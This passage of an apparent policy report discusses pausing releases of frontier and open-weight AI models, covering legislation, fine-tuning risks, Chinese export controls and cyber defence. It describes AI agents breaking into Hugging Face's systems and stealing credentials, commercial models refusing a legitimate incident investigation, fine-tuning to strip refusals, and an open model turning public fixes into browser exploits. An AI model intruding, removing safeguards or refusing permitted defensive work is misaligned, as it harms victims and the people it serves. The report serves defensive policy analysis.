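The bill covers a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It applies only if the computing used to develop the system is worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company would have to be able to stop the system, cut off users and shut it down completely.

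Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order these steps after a "covered incident", such as loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown, or unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

If someone runs a downloaded copy on a private machine, there is no covered company to receive the order. The government could stop Moonshot's own service if that service met the tests and the order were enforceable in China, but the private copies would keep running.

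A large American host could be covered, though the revenue test makes this unlikely for a cheap model. DeepSeek charges $0.87 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A host charging the same price, with no other income from the model, would have to sell about 575 trillion output tokens in a year to reach $500 million.

The department would have to update the bill's definitions every year and consider how developers release their weights. It could therefore extend the bill to smaller hosts, which would be worthwhile because a host can obey a shutdown order. It still couldn't add a shutdown switch to copies already on private machines.

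In an interview his office republished in August as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" and left open including them later in an alert system. Such a system could warn hosts and likely targets when someone finds a new way to misuse a published model.

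The bill also has a gap for closed models. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

### What fine-tuning can do

Rules for unmodified copies can refer to a particular set of weights, but fine-tuning creates new versions, and a rule that covers them has to distinguish the dangerous ones from thousands of harmless ones.

The easiest harmful change is to remove a model's refusals. This can take a few hundred examples and very little computing, because the model doesn't need to learn anything new. An authority is unlikely to notice the training, but it could notice the modified model if someone published it. Many people do publish such models. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

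Fine-tuning can also bring out a latent ability, which is something a model has partly learned but rarely does well. The training might use thousands of worked examples or repeated practice on computer-marked tasks. It can cost anywhere from very little to the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed in its worst-case study of gpt-oss. The original model's ordinary scores don't reveal this ability, so a regulator would have to test the fine-tuned version.

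Adding a dangerous ability that the model lacks is usually harder, because the attacker needs suitable data. To restore biology knowledge that a developer had filtered out, an attacker would have to collect specialist documents. To add hacking skills, the attacker might need practice networks and a way to check whether each attack worked. The training could still require only modest computing power. A cloud company might notice a very large training run, but it would struggle to distinguish a smaller one from ordinary work.

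Most fine-tuning has no harmful purpose. A hospital might train a model on a few thousand medical notes, while a university might use billions of tokens to teach a model a minority language. The university's project needs far more data and computing power than many harmful changes do. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can still weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

### The EU test for modified models

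The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

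Suppose Kimi K3 poses systemic risk and the modifier doesn't know how much computing Moonshot used. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At six operations for each weight in use, training Kimi K3 takes

6 × 103 billion ≈ 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

A modifier would have to train the model on about 5.4 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The table compares this with four smaller projects. The 300-million-token project is the same size as the largest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and the token counts for the other three are assumptions.

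| Change to Kimi K3 | Training text | Operations | Fraction of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | 1 million tokens | 6.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1/5,400,000 |
| Add knowledge of a dangerous field | 300 million tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 1/18,000 |
| Bring out a latent ability | 1 billion tokens | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1/5,400 |
| Teach a minority language | 50 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²² | 1/110 |

All four fall far below the threshold, and the harmless language project comes closest. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold would still miss all the harmful changes, and any threshold low enough to catch them would also catch the university.

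A well-funded attacker could also stay below the threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, reaching the threshold costs about $7 million. Someone could therefore spend $1 million making Kimi K3 more dangerous without becoming a provider under this test. Several people could also make small changes one after another, each well below the threshold.

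The test is meant to spare ordinary businesses from taking on a model developer's duties every time they adapt a model, which is a sensible aim. The Commission calls the test indicative, so a small change that greatly increased the risk could arguably still count. But an official who relied on the number alone would miss most of the changes that matter for a pause.

### Choosing a rule for modified versions

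A rule based on the amount of computing used is the easiest to check, at least when the training happens at a large cloud company. It works when a developer continues training a model on the scale of the original training. For smaller changes, the amount of computing is almost useless for judging the danger.

A rule based on purpose could make it a crime to fine-tune a model to attack hospitals or build a biological weapon, without restricting the hospital or the university. The offence would help prosecutors, but the official would get little warning. Investigators would usually learn of the purpose only after an attack or from other evidence, and a security company testing its clients' networks might use much the same training data as a criminal.

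A modified model's ability matters most for a pause because it determines whether the model crosses the threshold. A rule based on ability also doesn't require anyone to prove which model a version came from. Tom's Hardware notes that companies change and combine models until their origin is unclear, so a ban on "Kimi K3 and its derivatives" could lead to long disputes.

Testing every version thoroughly would be expensive. Suppose people publish 5,000 modified versions during a pause. At $42 per simulated attack attempt, 2,500 attempts per version would cost $525 million. Ten attempts per version would cost $2.1 million, and thorough tests of the 50 most worrying versions would add about $5.3 million. A government could afford that combination, and could save money by skipping versions of models far below the threshold. The quick test would miss some dangerous versions, since a model that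 succeeds in 20 percent of attempts has about an 11 percent chance of failing all ten.

A rule based on publication applies when someone shares modified weights, which is when one skilled person's work becomes available to everybody. It doesn't cover private fine-tuning, which a government mostly can't see anyway. The main download sites could ask uploaders which model they started from and what they changed. Someone who wants to hide a dangerous version can lie or use a torrent, so the rule would mostly reduce easy access to such versions.

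The most workable rule would depend on both whether a version is published and what it can do. Anyone could fine-tune a model without restriction until they wanted to publish the result. A version that might cross the threshold would then need a test, and one more dangerous than any model already public would have to meet the same conditions as a new open-weight release. The official could also add a criminal offence for deliberate misuse and ask cloud companies to report very large training runs.

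Versions that only remove refusals need separate treatment. They give nothing new to a skilled attacker, who could make the change alone, so an ability test would allow them whenever the original model was already public. But they help attackers who lack that skill. During a pause, the main download sites could remove such versions of any model above the threshold and offer them only to vetted safety researchers, who need them for testing.

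The rule also has to cover large changes that a developer presents as updates. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is Kimi K3 with further training. If the rule exempted modified versions of public models, a paused company could take Kimi K3, train it with a frontier company's computing power and publish the result as a fine-tuned version.

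## Reaching developers in other countries

A pause in American or European law binds companies that courts there can reach, but the strongest open-weight models come from China. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro were public by May 2026, and those of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by October. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 in July and promised to publish its weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The best American alternative, Amazon's Ergo, came out in December and was much further behind the closed frontier at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro had been.

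If Congress stopped every American open-weight release tomorrow, the best model an attacker could download would be the same as today. The EU's AI Act formally covers foreign companies that put models on the European market, but the European Commission has little leverage over a company with no staff, property or sales in the EU. China's government is best placed to stop the next Kimi model before its weights are released.

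### What Beijing has said

Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision to back open weights whatever the risk, but Webster thinks they read too much into one line. It came from the first of four points, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before anyone had built a large language model.

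He has no doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He can see why they would like the releases, because open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and help start-ups attract money and staff.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change it. When he wrote in August, British and American testers had recently found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated company networks, which gives Beijing more reason to worry about attacks on Chinese companies.

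Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China may decide, as the US did with Mythos, that such models are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Hogue-Spears argues in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing could control such a model by adding little to its existing compliance rules.

The Chinese government has shown that it will act when it fears losing AI technology. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's state planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong Zhihui, 2026), an article on China's new export rules. There is no comparable public case of the government blocking the release of a model's weights.

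### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to be in force. In the meantime, exporters must register certain transfers in advance.

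According to Rong, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 meets the size condition. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not, but it meets the ranking condition. The controls don't cover either model because their weights are already public.

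| What a Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a model abroad through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
| Keeps distributing weights that are already public | Not covered |
| Publishes the weights of a new model that meets a condition | Registration for now, then a simplified or automatic licence |
| Installs an unpublished model on servers abroad, or licenses it for use there | Restricted, so it needs a licence |
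| Exports technology for generating malicious code with AI | Prohibited |

The exemption therefore covers past releases, while new ones go through a light procedure. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later, so the interim rule didn't prevent that release either. In late November, People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, covered the release approvingly in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

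Chinese officials could still use the draft to hold back a dangerous model, because registration would give them advance notice of a release and licensing would let them refuse permission. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also restrict AI technology for discovering software vulnerabilities. If the ministry decided that this restriction or the ban on malicious code covered a general model with strong hacking skills, it could try to block publication. The ministry says it partly wants to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and alter malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

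As written, though, the draft is poorly suited to that purpose. Anyone who files the right papers normally gets an automatic licence. None of the three conditions measures danger, so a model with 500 billion parameters could help someone make a biological weapon without meeting any of them. The draft is also more lenient with published weights, which nobody can recall, than with a private licence to a foreign company, where the seller knows the customer. That makes sense if the aim is to keep ownership of valuable technology in China, but a rule meant to prevent misuse should be stricter with published weights.

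Officials had discussed stricter controls than those in the October draft. In July, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described talks between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about controls on open and closed models, with simple licences for weaker models and extensive monitoring for stronger ones. The draft would come close to that scheme if the ministry required a safety test at registration and stopped granting automatic licences to models that failed. A foreign official can propose these changes to Beijing but shouldn't plan a pause that depends on them.

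### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. AsiaOne reports that these controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. Amodei argues in his July post for Anthropic that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that chip controls also reduce misuse indirectly by hampering developers that American law can't reach.

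Tighter chip controls would barely delay the next open release, because its developer already has the chips. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has 100,000 chips, would have bought another 50,000 a year, and can now buy none. After six months it has 100,000 instead of 125,000, so a training run that would have taken five months takes about five weeks longer. After two years it has half the chips it would have had, and the same run takes ten months, or less than seven if smugglers supply half of the missing chips. Chip controls therefore suit a pause of years better than one of months.

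Better methods can also make up for missing chips. Moonshot says it raised computing efficiency by 250 percent for Kimi K3, according to Xinhua. Taken literally, that would let a company do slightly more work than before with a third of the chips. But American companies are improving their methods too.

Tighter chip controls could leave Chinese companies with weaker models but more reason to publish them. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve users and train their next models with the chips they have. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the models for users.

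### Action against distillation

Closed developers can cut off accounts that seem to be collecting answers to train a rival model (distillation), and governments can punish the companies behind them. Acting against distillation may be the easiest measure politically, since Amodei wants it and the July open letter in favour of open weights also accepted targeted legal and commercial measures against it.

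A developer can close an account the same day, but someone copying its model keeps the answers they already have and can open another account or buy access through a reseller. The next open release is probably too far along to be affected much, so most of the effect would be on later models. The only published figure for that effect is an industry estimate of about seven months, which IFP cites.

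No government has yet tried this on a large enough scale to test the estimate. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies, but the case concerned a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Sanctions for theft may deter spies and dishonest employees, but they don't stop anyone from sending a closed model large numbers of questions.

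### Conditions on market access

A government could let large hosting companies offer a foreign model only if its developer had submitted it for testing before publishing the weights. The rule would be meant to influence the developer, since attackers could still get the model elsewhere. Moonshot would have some reason to care about such a rule, because its licence for Kimi K3 lets it negotiate terms with large hosts that sell access to the model.

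Once such a rule existed, it could affect the next release within weeks, probably by delaying it until the test was finished. Z.ai has already voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights while security partners examined the model. But there is no evidence that a Chinese developer would cancel a release to keep its American customers. Chinese models are popular in many countries, and Xinhua puts their share of Hugging Face downloads over the past year at 41 percent.

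A condition gives a developer a reason to cooperate only if the developer can meet it. In October, the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That order may protect government data, but it gives Moonshot no reason to test its models, because it excludes Chinese companies however safe their models are.

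### What Trump and Xi agreed

An agreement with China could have the largest effect on the next release, since Beijing could order the company to stop it. Negotiating an agreement could take years.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington on 25 September 2026. Both sides confirmed that they had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (New Vision, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither agreement limits what a company may train or publish.

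Trump seems less worried about AI than Xi. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Still, when China's commerce ministry protested a month later against the American sanctions and the ban in federal agencies, it also asked Washington to make good use of the dialogue.

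The incident channel could be useful for open weights because Chinese developers often launch a model on their own service before releasing its weights. AISI and CAISI, for example, released their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before anyone could download the model. If testers found something alarming before the weights were released, Washington could use the channel to ask Beijing to delay the release. The two governments would have to agree beforehand that the channel covers such warnings, and preferably also agree on what test result would justify one.

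### A narrower agreement on biological weapons

Amodei writes that mandatory testing would be effective only if it were global, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. An engineered virus released anywhere could reach Chinese cities as easily as American ones.

The two countries could agree that no company in either will publish the weights of a model that crosses a stated biological threshold, even if the model crosses it only after harmful fine-tuning. They would give up much less than they would under a pause. Very few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, whereas hacking skill is hard to separate from the coding skill that sells these models. Both countries' spies and soldiers also want good hacking tools.

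Such an agreement would be easier to check than a pause on training. Training happens inside data centres, so each side would have to send inspectors or trust the other. Publication is visible to everyone, and each government could test the other's published models. Governments would still discover a breach only after people had downloaded the weights, but a government that expects to be caught has more reason to stop the release. Each side could run its own tests before publication without sharing its most dangerous test questions with the other.

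The United States and China set a modest precedent when they agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, another narrow promise that requires little of either. That agreement doesn't show that either country would accept limits on a commercial product.

The agreement wouldn't prevent cyberattacks, loss of control or the secret military models that Amodei fears most, and it wouldn't bind developers in third countries. It might also come too late, because a model that exceeds its limit may already be public. The US government would also need the power to stop American companies from publishing such models, and Congress has not passed a law for that purpose.

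### Whether a domestic pause only shifts the lead abroad

Critics of a pause can point out that nothing agreed in September would make a Chinese company wait. While American companies paused, Moonshot and Z.ai could keep training models, and customers could switch to them. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index at a third of the price of Claude Fable 5, according to Xinhua. Hall reports that Stoica doubts restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere, and each strong Chinese release makes that doubt more persuasive. Webster believes open models appeal partly because they challenge expensive American ones, so Beijing might even see an American pause as an opportunity.

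Supporters of a pause can reply that the lead in capability shifts slowly, even if customers may switch quickly. Washington's restriction of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, reported by Hogue-Spears, was a small test of this. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next month, yet the best public closed models were still about three months ahead in December. This is weak evidence about a real pause, because the restriction didn't stop the whole American industry from training, but it does count against the idea that any American restraint immediately gives up the lead.

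Supporters also argue that the US government can hardly ask the Chinese government to hold back a model while American companies are selling stronger ones. A pause would give US negotiators something to offer in return, along with a threshold and test results that Chinese scientists could check. It is uncertain whether the Chinese government would respond, and Trump has shown little interest in making the offer.

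Critics are right that American companies would lose their lead in a long pause that China doesn't join, and that they would lose customers even in a short one. But American companies would probably keep their lead in capability if the pause were shorter than Chinese developers' lag. To allow for both cases, an official could have the best foreign open-weight model tested every month and end the ban on release once that model matches the withheld one. Restrictions meant to prevent loss of control inside American companies would need a separate end date, because a Chinese release doesn't make those companies' own models safer.

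## Using the pause to prepare defences

The time before open-weight models catch up is valuable only if defenders use it. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the strongest closed models, and found that it had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. In that time, defenders have to get access to the closed model, use it to find software flaws, fix them and get the updates onto people's machines. When a comparable open-weight model appears, they have to test again.

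Preparation time starts when defenders get the model, so a release pause can give them much more of it than a training pause. Suppose open-weight models lag closed ones by six months and each month of pause slows open-weight developers by a fifth of a month. If a closed developer withholds a finished model for six months but lets selected defenders use it from the first day, they have about seven months before an open-weight model matches it. If the government instead stops the developer from training the model for six months, defenders get it six months later and have only about five weeks. They can work with older models in the meantime, but those will miss some flaws that the new one can find.

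### Early access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave defenders this kind of head start in April 2026. It decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

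The head start ended around the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The first partners therefore had about five months to prepare, and the organisations that joined in June had about three. A hospital outside the programme had no access to the model during this period, but it benefited when its suppliers fixed their software.

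There is little public evidence of harm so far. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that by 6 October nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That is mildly reassuring, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran it on their own machine.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May with the same title as the announcement. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

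Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious. They confirmed that about 91 percent were real flaws and 62 percent were serious. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

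The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could have used them. Anthropic was also only a few weeks into the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public.

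But the backlog was still there in September. The security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings from Anthropic five months after launch. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. At that pace, maintainers would need more than four years to fix the ones already reported. The ledger misses many fixes, since Mozilla alone had made 271 and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But even if the true pace were five times as fast, fixing the reported flaws would take about ten months, which is longer than the usual lag.

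Companies can move much faster with their own code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report and approve a change. This suggests open-source projects need paid staff to check and fix flaws more than they need another few months. An official could set aside money for this before a pause begins. According to Uren, OpenAI has started a similar effort, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits.

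The wider software industry has also been publishing many more flaws. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Much of this is probably good news, because organisations usually publish a flaw once they have a fix. But every fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it against anyone who hasn't updated.

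### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them to users. Until the next version arrives, an attacker can study the fix while users' browsers still have the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how well an open-weight model could take advantage of this gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe an experiment meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model worked without further help after this instruction. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that could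 read a file on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

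The low price leaves out a lot of preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research in total, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. It also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, none of which worked. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. A criminal would also have to avoid being caught and get people to visit the page.

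Still, the result is a serious warning about update schedules. Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid attracting attention, but the model recognised them anyway. The six versions came out about a week apart, which was also too slow. A fix that missed one release had to wait about seven days for the next, so an attacker who needed two days to turn it into an attack would have had about five days in which every Firefox user was vulnerable.

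Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and move them from test versions to the main release more quickly. Keeping fixes private is awkward for an open-source project because outside volunteers normally review changes in public. Releasing fixes sooner has fewer drawbacks, though it gives developers less time to catch a fix that breaks something else.

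A pause can give software companies time to change their release process, but developers will keep finding flaws after it ends, and each new fix will give attackers another opportunity. The official should therefore ask companies how many days their fixes take to reach users, as well as how many flaws they have fixed.

### Getting updates installed

Firefox is an easy case because it updates itself. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) looked at 18 Firefox fixes from early 2026 and found a median wait of 19 days before release. Mozilla has since moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Microsoft's service for managing Windows updates typically takes seven days to get an update to 90 percent of an organisation's enrolled machines, and those machines don't have to restart until day 11.

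These timings used to be good enough. The WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, so a company that installed updates within a month was safe from it. If attackers can prepare an exploit in a day or two, the same company is exposed for weeks.

Some equipment takes far longer to update. Medical devices and factory controllers often have fixed maintenance periods or run software that only the manufacturer can change. A hospital may therefore be unable to update a scanner during a six-month pause.

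In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States told business leaders to prepare quickly for more capable AI models. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates faster, deal with unsupported equipment, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse their response to an attack.

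Most of this is ordinary advice, as the agencies acknowledge, but it suits a pause because much of it doesn't depend on a software fix. The hospital could move its scanner to a separate network within weeks. Uren took the statement to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep dangerous models from malicious people. The statement itself contains nothing about restricting models, and an official can follow its advice with or without a pause.

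### Testing again with each new model

Epoch AI's failure to break Chrome may already be an outdated result. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five days after Epoch AI's report, and Ament and colleagues had warned that this model might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. A browser maker should repeat the experiment whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out. The test costs about $100,000, which is cheap for a company like Google, and a public institute could pay for it on behalf of smaller projects.

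Defenders also need to keep using the newest closed models. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes to Mozilla, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports. Mozilla had checked the code with Mythos Preview only months earlier. Some of the 81 may have been in newer code, but one round of fixes evidently doesn't make a large program safe from the next model. A pause that also stopped defenders from getting stronger closed models would make it harder to find and fix such flaws.

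### Hugging Face and the models that refused

Closed models helped defenders in Project Glasswing, but they didn't help Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

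The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help identify which credentials the agents had touched. Speed mattered because an intruder can use a stolen credential until someone cancels it. Running the model privately also kept the credentials and the attack data inside the company.

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face also used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. In its own account, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the later analysis and doesn't name the model behind its detection system. The incident is therefore good evidence that an open-weight model can speed up an investigation, but not that one stopped the attack.

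A pause on new closed releases would not have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, which was already public. Whether to hold back the next open-weight model is a harder question, because defenders would lose it too. GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that helped Hugging Face, broke into Firefox in Epoch AI's tests.

Better access to closed models would reduce this problem. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access that block fewer requests from qualified security professionals. A company has to apply before an attack, because it can't wait for approval while intruders are in its network. Hugging Face advises defenders to also have a capable model ready on their own machines, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. An official could ask closed developers to approve hospitals, utilities and incident-response firms during the first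 weeks of a pause.

### Why biology takes longer

A software company can copy a fix to millions of machines in a day at almost no cost. A vaccine has to go through human trials, and then factories have to make it and health workers deliver it. Developers usually can't start on a vaccine until they know which virus they are fighting, so they can't use a pause to finish one against an unknown virus.

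COVID-19 shows how long it takes to develop a defence when things go well. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about 11 months later. It was the fastest vaccine development in history, and it built on years of earlier research. Two years after the sequence was published, about half of the world's people were fully vaccinated. Amodei's view that a defence would take years even in the best case is reasonable if "defence" means protecting most people.

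DNA screening can stop an attack earlier. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check each order against the sequences of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. A company that already screens could add a new sequence to its checks within days or weeks. But a customer refused by one supplier can try another that doesn't screen. Closing that gap requires rules in many countries, which would probably take more than a year.

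The table compares these defences with a lag of about six months. The times for old equipment and DNA screening are rough judgements.

| Defence | Time needed | Possible within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship a browser fix | About a week | Yes |
| Update most of an organisation's managed Windows machines | 7 to 11 days | Yes |
| Fix one serious open-source flaw | Two weeks on average | Yes |
| Fix the reported open-source flaws | Ten months at five times the recorded pace | Only with many more people |
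| Replace old medical and industrial equipment | Often years | No, but owners can isolate much of it |
| Add a sequence to existing DNA screening | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Get nearly all DNA suppliers to screen | Probably more than a year | No |
| Develop a vaccine and protect half the world | About two years for COVID-19 | No |

For browsers, phones and large online services, two or three months of early access is probably enough to fix the worst flaws a new model finds, because their makers can update them directly. Companies and hospitals need closer to six months, since their staff must test updates and reorganise networks while keeping everything running. Six months isn't enough for old equipment or neglected open-source projects unless the official also pays for isolation and repairs.

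A pause of a few months is too short to prepare a vaccine. A longer pause on closed developers wouldn't help much if open-weight developers reached the same biological threshold in the meantime, and they may already have reached it. Officials can still use a short pause to improve screening at the largest DNA suppliers and to stock up on masks and other protection that works against many viruses.
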